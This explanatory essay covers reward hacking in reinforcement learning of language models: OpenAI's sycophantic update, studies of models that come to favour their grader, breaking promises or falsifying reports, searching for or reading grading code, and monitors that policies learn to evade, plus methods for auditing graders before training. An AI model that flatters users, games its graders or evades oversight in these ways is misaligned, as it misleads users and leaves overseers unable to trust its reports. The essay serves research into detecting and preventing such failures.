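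OpenAI's test results before release mostly looked good. The automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

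The user trial was a poor check on this reward. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so it was testing the model with the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. A similar problem arose in the experiments where the judge's ratings and the standard contained the same errors.

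The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over behavioural problems even when the numerical results look good.

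### How a useful signal can spoil a better one

Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal gives a good answer 1 point more than a bad one and deducts 0.1 for flattery. Users' votes give a good answer 0.4 points more than a bad one, and a flattering answer 0.3 more than a plain one. A third signal rewards up-to-date facts and is unaffected by flattery. The developer combines the three with weights that add up to 1.

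| Weight on primary signal | Weight on votes | Weight on third signal | Net reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.01 |

Flattery raises the combined reward only when both signals are added. The third signal neither rewards nor penalizes flattery, but adding it leaves the primary signal with too little weight to offset the user feedback. The combined reward still strongly favours good answers over bad ones, so a test of correctness would not reveal the problem. Flattery gains only 0.01, but GRPO's normalization would magnify that gain in any group whose answers are equally good.

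On their own, the votes in this example easily beat chance. Among equally flattering answers, they separate good from bad with the equivalent of J = 0.4, which would be enough for learning if their errors were random. But a developer who already has a better signal needs to compare training with and without the votes. The votes' accuracy alone cannot show whether adding them helps, because the result also depends on their weight and on which of their errors the other signals correct. When the primary signal and the votes are the only signals, flattery does not increase the combined reward as long as the votes have less than a quarter of the weight.

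OpenAI's account includes no weights and no results from a run that left out only the votes. The company also calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that a reward can fail in this way than that any particular change caused the failure.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers many more runs. It reports that a model's behaviour after imitation training is a guide to its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that the prevalence of a trait can change dramatically in between. Predictions improved when the researchers combined a trait's initial prevalence with its selective advantage, meaning how much more reward answers with the trait earn. For the reward itself, they use the equation

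$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\,\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where R is the average reward, η the learning rate, κ a constant and σ_R the standard deviation of rewards within a group. After fitting κη on a single run, the researchers predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

The same kind of update implies that a trait found in a share x of answers spreads at a rate proportional to x(1 − x) times its advantage. With the same advantage, a trait in 5% of answers would spread about a fifth as fast as one in half of them. The researchers used their predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted traits, such as template-heavy answers and needless formatting. This suggests that developers can correct a known side effect of a reward at scale. But they have to know which trait to look for, and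 in April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the trait that mattered in that case.

### Bad habits that spread beyond the task

Sycophancy appeared in the conversations that OpenAI was training the model to have, but a faulty grader may also change how a model behaves on tasks the grader never scored. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in environments from the company's production training and found that models that learned to exploit the graders also behaved worse on prompts unlike those in training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists deception and research sabotage among the misbehaviours to which reward hacking may spread.

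The Anthropic researchers also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer tells the model that the exploit is acceptable, so using it no longer defies the developer. The grader stays faulty and the model may still learn the exploit, but it is less likely to learn that ignoring the developer's wishes is rewarded. According to later researchers, this helps only partly and can still leave undesirable behaviour in other settings.

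The finding matters for any competence threshold based on task scores. A policy that learns an exploit might lose only a few points on the task and still learn something harmful elsewhere. Its score might not drop at all, because it can learn the exploit alongside the intended skill.

### Models that side with the grader

One explanation for the spread is that the policy learns a general aim to please whatever grades it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and the longer paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* call this reward-seeking and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models for deception and similar behaviour.

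The researchers first generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For instance, the grader might like single quotation marks in computer code while users like double ones. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is

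$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite of } f)$$

where R is how often the model's work shows feature f. If the first copy uses single quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The conflict between the authorities is essential. A model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it, and follow it for their sake.

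The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other authorities. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

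In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether the model should put honesty or task completion first.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
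| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents. The model became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task completed. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern. A developer who trained this model with an honesty grader might therefore see excellent results but learn little about how the model would act without that grader.

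The method has weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues tested it by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right target for all three. On the other three task sets, the version trained to please users scored as slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. Changes between checkpoints are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any single gap. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints might absorb or recall the documents better, but concluded that this could not adequately explain the increase.

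The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the increase may be specific to o3. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because OpenAI has not made the o3 checkpoints public.

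Højmark and colleagues recount related evidence from Anthropic's models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward. When Anthropic suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's training reward fell, which suggests that it was using this representation to earn reward.

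Training on faulty feedback can strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to exploit their graders. When the models chose between two programming styles, the training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. This comparison is more direct than the one between o3 checkpoints because it compares each model with its unmodified version. But Redwood trained these models specifically to cheat, so the figures can't show how much reward-seeking an ordinary, mostly accurate grader would cause.

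Even an accurate grader may not prevent reward-seeking. A policy that tries to do the task and a policy that tries to please a perfect grader give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so training can't favour the first. They behave differently once the grader makes a mistake or is absent. For the same reason, punishing bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model more about what its grader detects.

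Reward-seeking would also weaken a protection seen in the smaller experiments, where a policy that never wrote a particular word could not discover that the verifier rewarded it. A policy that reasons about its grader can work out what the grader probably checks and try that, without having to find a flaw by chance. On tests designed to elicit such behaviour, the o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts. The initial frequency of an exploit therefore may not predict the risk well with more capable policies.

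### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Training variety may be one such pressure. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Nearly every training environment has a grader, so reward-seeking can be reinforced in many of them.

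A simple calculation makes the hypothesis plausible. Suppose a developer divides training evenly among 100 kinds of task. A skill that helps with only one of them gets 1% of the training. Suppose also that practising reward-seeking on one task strengthens it on every other task by a fifth as much. On each task, it then gets the equivalent of

$$\frac{1 + 99 \times 0.2}{100} \approx 21\%$$

of the training, about 21 times as much as the narrow skill. Ding's explanation of collapse in self-training has the same form, with a shared preference overtaking the answers to individual problems as their number grows.

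*Physics of RL* analyzes a toy model in which an AI can solve each task with or without reasoning about reward. In its simulations, reward-seeking could become dominant even when it was initially very rare, given enough different environments. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed. This result assumes that thinking about reward helps the AI on average and that the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The toy model also leaves out any downside of reasoning about the grader, and a reader of the essay pointed out that reward-seeking might not help if it merely duplicated a skill the AI had to learn anyway.

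Training on many tasks with different graders is a standard precaution against narrow exploits, such as using a phrase that one grader favours, because exploiting any one grader's blind spot should then earn the model less reward. If the hypothesis is right, this variety also gives the model more incentive to learn how graders work in general. So far, the evidence that this happens in commercial training is indirect. The o3 study compared earlier and later checkpoints of one run, not runs with more and less variety, so it can't separate the effect of variety from that of longer training.

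### Remedies that work with imperfect graders

Many developers add a monitor that reads the policy's work and lowers the reward when it detects cheating. The policy can learn to exploit this overseer too, and Hu and colleagues warn that the monitor may be useful early in training but fail to detect reward hacking later.

When the monitor detects cheating, their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. The removed parameters are meant to hold the habit of cheating in general, including forms the monitor would have missed. GRAFT worked in experiments with small models and simple monitors, but those experiments did not test it at commercial scale.

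OpenAI instead added a small amount of data with good examples to a realistic reinforcement learning set-up. The data tested traits such as concern for human welfare under pressure or with competing incentives. The resulting model was more truthful, more open to correction, and better on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception. Good habits can apparently spread to other tasks, as bad habits learned from a faulty grader may. However, a reward-seeking model might also do well on such evaluations because it recognizes what they reward, so better scores alone can't show that its aims have changed.

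## Estimating before training whether an overseer is good enough

The simplest way to test an overseer before training is to have the current policy answer some of the training questions, determine which answers are correct, and compare the overseer's verdicts with those results. This gives an estimate of J, and therefore of the direction in which random errors would push the policy.

### Estimating J from labelled answers

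Suppose a developer collects 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the overseer accepts 80 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones. The estimated J is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With n answers of each kind, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})+\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n}}$$

which is 0.061 here, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.62. Two hundred labels are plenty to show that this overseer beats chance.

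Testing an overseer close to chance takes a larger sample. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.45, the true J is 0.1, and the developer needs about 190 answers of each kind to shrink the margin of error to 0.1. Even then, the estimate will fall below 0.1 about half the time, and in those cases the interval will include zero. The developer needs about 390 of each kind for an 80% chance of confirming that J is positive. That is still far fewer than El Mansouri and colleagues' bound requires for estimating J to within 10%, because here only the sign matters.

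The developer has to check more answers when either correct or incorrect ones are rare. If the policy solves 5% of the questions, the developer has to check about 3,800 answers to find 190 correct ones.

Several answers to the same question also provide less information than as many answers to different questions. If the 100 answers of each kind included eight per question, with the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite, they would provide only as much information as about 21 independent answers, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.24 to 0.76. Taking one correct and one wrong answer from each of many questions avoids this problem and prevents an overseer from scoring well merely by recognizing easy questions. But it leaves out the questions that the policy never solves, on which any update comes from the overseer's mistakes.

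The overseer needs to be tested with the same prompt it will have in training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compared two prompts for the same judge, which had no reference answers. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution while looking at the policy's answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first.

### Flaws too rare for the sample

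If one wrong answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that guarantees acceptance, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 100 wrong answers won't include it. When a flaw doesn't appear in n answers, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Even if the sample did include one such answer, the estimated J would hardly change, yet GRPO can make the phrase common.

Samples become very small when a developer looks at each task separately. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran the ones that passed the weak tests against the larger test set. On one task, only four programs passed the weak tests, and none failed the larger set. That result is still compatible with 60% of passing programs for that task being wrong.

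Over all tasks, though, these small samples were good predictors of where the reward would be wrong. The share of false acceptances in a task's sample had a rank correlation of 0.80 with their share among rewarded programs during training, and adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation. On tasks where the sample had revealed a problem, 46% of rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Two models from other developers gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

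Developers could not have predicted from the audit how much these errors would matter. The errors did almost no damage, though a developer who saw these figures might well have expected serious damage.

### Error rates that change during training

J measured on the current policy's answers can overstate how reliable the overseer will be on later ones. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own judgments of its answers to school arithmetic problems, and kept it from reasoning at length so that it would make many mistakes. The judge's FPR rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and its J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. It approved 94% of the trained policy's answers, of which only 20% were correct. The J of a Llama judge that had taken no part in training also fell on the new answers, from 0.27 to 0.08, so a second judge is a poor substitute for gold labels.

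An overseer's error rates also vary with the ability of the policy it judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no access to reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

Zhou proposes a risk score that a developer can compute before training:

$$\text{risk} = \text{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

where a is the policy's accuracy. This is simply the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. It was about 0.51 for the arithmetic policy and 0.31 for a smaller model that wrote programs. Zhou reports that the score correctly ranked the settings by how far the judge came to overstate the policy's accuracy. Part of this success is automatic, however, since a judge can't overstate a policy's accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong.

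Not every judge deteriorates. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing reference answers. They adjusted these probabilities to match 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept the adjustment fixed. They also recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers sampled in training was actually correct, but did not use this in the reward.

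The table compares this judge with an ordinary one built on the same model. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a judge gives and the share of answers that are correct.

| Reward | Policy's score on MATH-500 | Calibration error in training | AUC in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2% | | |
| Random | 72.8% | | |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.943 |
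| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.956 |
| Gold labels | 76.9% | | |

Throughout the 100 steps, the calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking. The evidence that calibration helped the policy is weaker, because the policies trained with the two judges differed by only 1.3 points, within the margin of error, and each reward had a single run. In GRPO, a judge that is equally overconfident about every answer in a group gives the same advantages as a calibrated one.

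The judge did worse on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, with a reward that gave partial credit for correct steps. On average, the judge gave answers a 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still recognized 65% of correct answers and accepted about 10% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.55. Its FPR stayed steady for all 50 steps. The policy gained 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 with gold labels.

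The labelled answers used for calibration came from problems of mixed difficulty, so they were a poor guide to a set on which most answers were wrong. Labels from the intended training questions would have revealed the overconfidence. The judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy and the runs were short, so its stability might not have held in a longer run or with a judge closer in size to the policy.

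### How well benchmark accuracy predicts results

A developer could avoid labelling altogether by choosing a reward model that does well on a public benchmark. Razin and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this approach. Benchmark answers usually come from models other than the policy being trained, and accuracy doesn't measure reward variance, the spread of scores over the policy's own answers. Wang's blind test of predictors for language-model judges was inconclusive, but Shang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison for reward models.

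The researchers trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, three times per pair. They used another reward model as the standard for measuring each policy's true improvement. They then compared these gains with each reward model's ranking accuracy and with a harm-aware version of that accuracy based on their theory. The harm-aware version ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answer scores below the policy's average reward.

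Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with them stayed below 0.4, and some of the correlations in the study were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, so even the advantage over ordinary accuracy is uncertain. Accuracy on examples from the policy's training set predicted the gains much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark.

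The table shows four of the reward models, including those with the highest and lowest published benchmark scores. The gains are in units of the standard's score.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Accuracy on training examples | Gain, Llama 3B | Gain, Llama 1B | Gain, OLMo 1B | Gain, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 84.1 | 79.6% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 2.18 |
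| OffsetBias-8B | 64.8 | 86.4% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 2.19 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 39.0 | 82.8% | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 77.8% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.01 |

The InternLM2 reward model had the sixth-highest accuracy on training examples. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest gain for OLMo and the smallest for the larger Llama model, and it severely damaged the other two policies. When a GPT-4 model compared the smaller Llama's answers before and after this training, it preferred the new ones only 0.9% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy didn't predict this damage either. It was 85% for the smaller Llama, higher than for several reward models that helped that policy.

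Benchmark accuracy did not identify InternLM2 as the one failure. Its score was low, but RM-Gemma-2B scored even lower and improved all four policies. The other 12 reward models produced fairly similar gains for any given policy, between 0.35 and 0.46 for the smaller Llama, so choosing the most accurate of them would have mattered much less than avoiding InternLM2.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first

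Lyu and colleagues measured the policy as well as the judge. They studied 14 known types of degenerate answer, which contain no real solution but fool some judges even when the judge can see the reference answer. For each type, they calculated its exposure, the policy's rate of producing it times the judge's FPR on it. Multiplying by the number of answers sampled per training step gives the expected number of rewarded answers of that type:

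$$E = N\,p\,\text{FPR}$$

Here N is 256 answers per step and p is the share of the policy's answers of the given type. In one run, type A made up 2.46% of the policy's answers and fooled the judge on 69% of questions. Type B made up 0.66% and fooled it on 86%. The judge was more vulnerable to B, but A was more common and was expected to earn 4.3 rewards per step, compared with 1.5 for B. The policy exploited A first, at step 40.

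The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and seven judges. Before training, the researchers measured the judges' FPR on 471 questions and the policy's rates from 4,000 answers per set of questions. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure ranked the type the policy exploited first as the highest. The last column, based on 24 of the runs, shows how well each measure separated exploited types from the rest.

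| Measured before training | First exploited type named correctly | AUC for exploited types |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | | 0.379 |

FPR alone identified the dangerous types well, since judges reject many types almost every time. Exposure mainly improved predictions of which dangerous type would come first. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation with an AUC below 0.5, meaning that the more accurate judges tended to be the exploited ones. For example, a judge with 97.9% balanced accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard questions, while the model its developers built it from, with 93.3%, was exploited in only one.

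The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they chose two types so that exposure favoured one while either FPR or the policy's rate favoured the other. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. In the other four, they blocked one type with a rule, and the predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first exploited type in three.

Exposure also roughly predicted the step at which exploitation would begin, which was about 280 divided by the expected number of rewards per step. It did not predict which type would eventually dominate. In the example above, type B became established ten steps after type A but had replaced A by the end of the run, because the judge accepted B more often.

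### Hard questions and artificial seeding

All the exploitation occurred on hard questions, of which the original policy solved about 17%. On easy questions, of which it solved 76%, even types with high exposure did not spread. GRPO's normalization helps explain the difference. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

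This is 1.87 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers and 0.69 when it accepts 65%, which are roughly its acceptance rates on the hard and easy questions. A successful exploit therefore receives more than twice as much when few honest answers succeed.

A type of answer also has to be accepted more often than the policy's average answer to gain ground. If a judge accepts 65% of all answers, training will discourage a type that it accepts only 60% of the time. This probably explains the one wrong prediction. The judge accepted the predicted type on 30% of questions, but it accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the type had almost no advantage. A score that takes this into account,

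$$\frac{p\,(\text{FPR}-q)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, although it also named the wrong type in that run. The score resembles conditional advantage, except that it uses the judge's verdicts instead of gold labels.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers had to teach the policy to give degenerate answers. The original policy gave them so rarely that it would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step from any type, even if the judge had accepted every degenerate answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on a mix of correct and degenerate answers. Degenerate answers made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the two-type runs. In three runs without this fine-tuning, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. The study therefore provides good evidence about which of several available exploits a policy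 will adopt first, but little evidence about how often exploits arise naturally.

A type that never appears in a sample of 4,000 answers could still earn up to 0.19 rewards per step, so its absence doesn't make it safe in a long training run. At that rate, exploitation might begin around step 1,500, though this estimate extends the researchers' timing formula far beyond their data. The method also doesn't score types that nobody has listed.

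### Automated searches for faults

If the verifier is a program, a developer can extend the list by fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on many altered inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes a version for training rewards. The method starts from questions with known answers and alters responses in specific ways, such as putting the right number in the working and a wrong one at the end. A loose and a strict version of the verifier then grade every response, and the developer inspects those that only the loose version accepts. Nobody has to label the responses, because each alteration determines whether the result is correct.

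Ray first tested verifiers with deliberate faults. A mathematics verifier accepted 83% of the wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. In each of 100 trials, a search that could see only the rewards fooled the faulty verifier within four attempts. The search's task was easier because it chose from a fixed set of responses designed around the faults.

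Tests of open-source checkers show that an FPR can be misleading by itself. Math-Verify, a checker for mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. A validator for structured data accepted none of 80 faulty responses because it could not read any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting the FPR together with the share of responses that the verifier accepts and the share it can read.

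Searches can find faults in other overseers too, but the results depend on how much effort goes into the search. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker found a wrong program that passed the tests on 18.4% of software tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. In another, researchers searched a language-model judge's own likely outputs for text that would fool it, and got the judge to accept more than 90% of wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and data set. More realistic additions to an answer worked at most 58% of the time on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen or Gemma.

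A search for faults in the overseer may find none because it was too weak. Even if it finds many, training may still go well, because the policy may never produce the answers that trigger them. The developer therefore also needs to estimate exposure, which is how often the policy produces those answers. A sample from the policy is enough for this if the developer can recognize each kind of answer in it.

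### Short pilot runs

Before training, a developer can simulate some of the pressure that training would put on the overseer by drawing several answers to each question and keeping the one the overseer scores highest. The developer can then use gold labels to check whether the selected answers are better than average. Zhou found that this kind of selection reproduced the judge's failure in programming and competition mathematics without changing the policy. But selection can only expose flaws in answers the policy already gives.

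A pilot run tests the policy, overseer and training method together. The developer trains the policy briefly on the overseer's feedback, then scores the policy's answers to separate questions that have gold labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment is a useful model because it also included runs with random rewards, as a floor for the gain, and runs with gold labels, as a ceiling.

Very short pilots can underestimate or overestimate the effect of longer training. After 25 steps on the hard problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy was no better than before training, but it had improved by step 50. In Wang's experiments, an apparent early gain turned into a large loss.

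A single pilot may also miss a failure that occurs in only some runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs with the same judge collapsed on mathematics. If each run has a 50% chance of collapsing, one pilot would miss the problem half the time, and three would all miss it one time in eight.

A pilot with 500 test problems and four answers to each can reveal a collapse in the final scores but not a one-point loss. Agnihotri and Kapoor's results at that size had a margin of error of about 1.8 points, and scoring the same checkpoint twice gave 74.9% and 73.9%.

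Running the pilot on a smaller model saves money, but the result may not carry over to the larger model. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, the same reward model improved the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and ruined the 1-billion-parameter one.

### A procedure in order of cost

These tests complement each other, so a developer can start with the cheapest and stop as soon as the overseer fails one. The order below assumes the developer can afford to label a few hundred answers.

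1. **Label a sample.** Collect about 200 correct and 200 wrong answers from the policy on the intended training questions, and estimate J. This can rule out an overseer that is misleading or useless on average. If J turns out to be close to zero, the developer needs more labels to determine its sign.
2. **Search for faults.** Run the overseer on altered answers and known tricks, and record how many responses it can read. This can rule out the specific faults tested, but not others.
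3. **Calculate exposure.** Sample several thousand answers from the policy, count those that would trigger each known fault, and multiply by the overseer's FPR on them. This can make early exploitation of the known faults unlikely. Hard questions deserve the most attention.
4. **Select the overseer's favourites.** Keep the highest-scoring of several answers to each question and check a sample against gold labels. This can rule out an overseer that already prefers worse answers from the current policy.
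5. **Run pilots.** Train the actual policy several times, with random rewards and gold labels for comparison. This can rule out large and frequent failures within the length of the pilot. For anything later, the developer has to keep checking new answers against gold labels during the full run.
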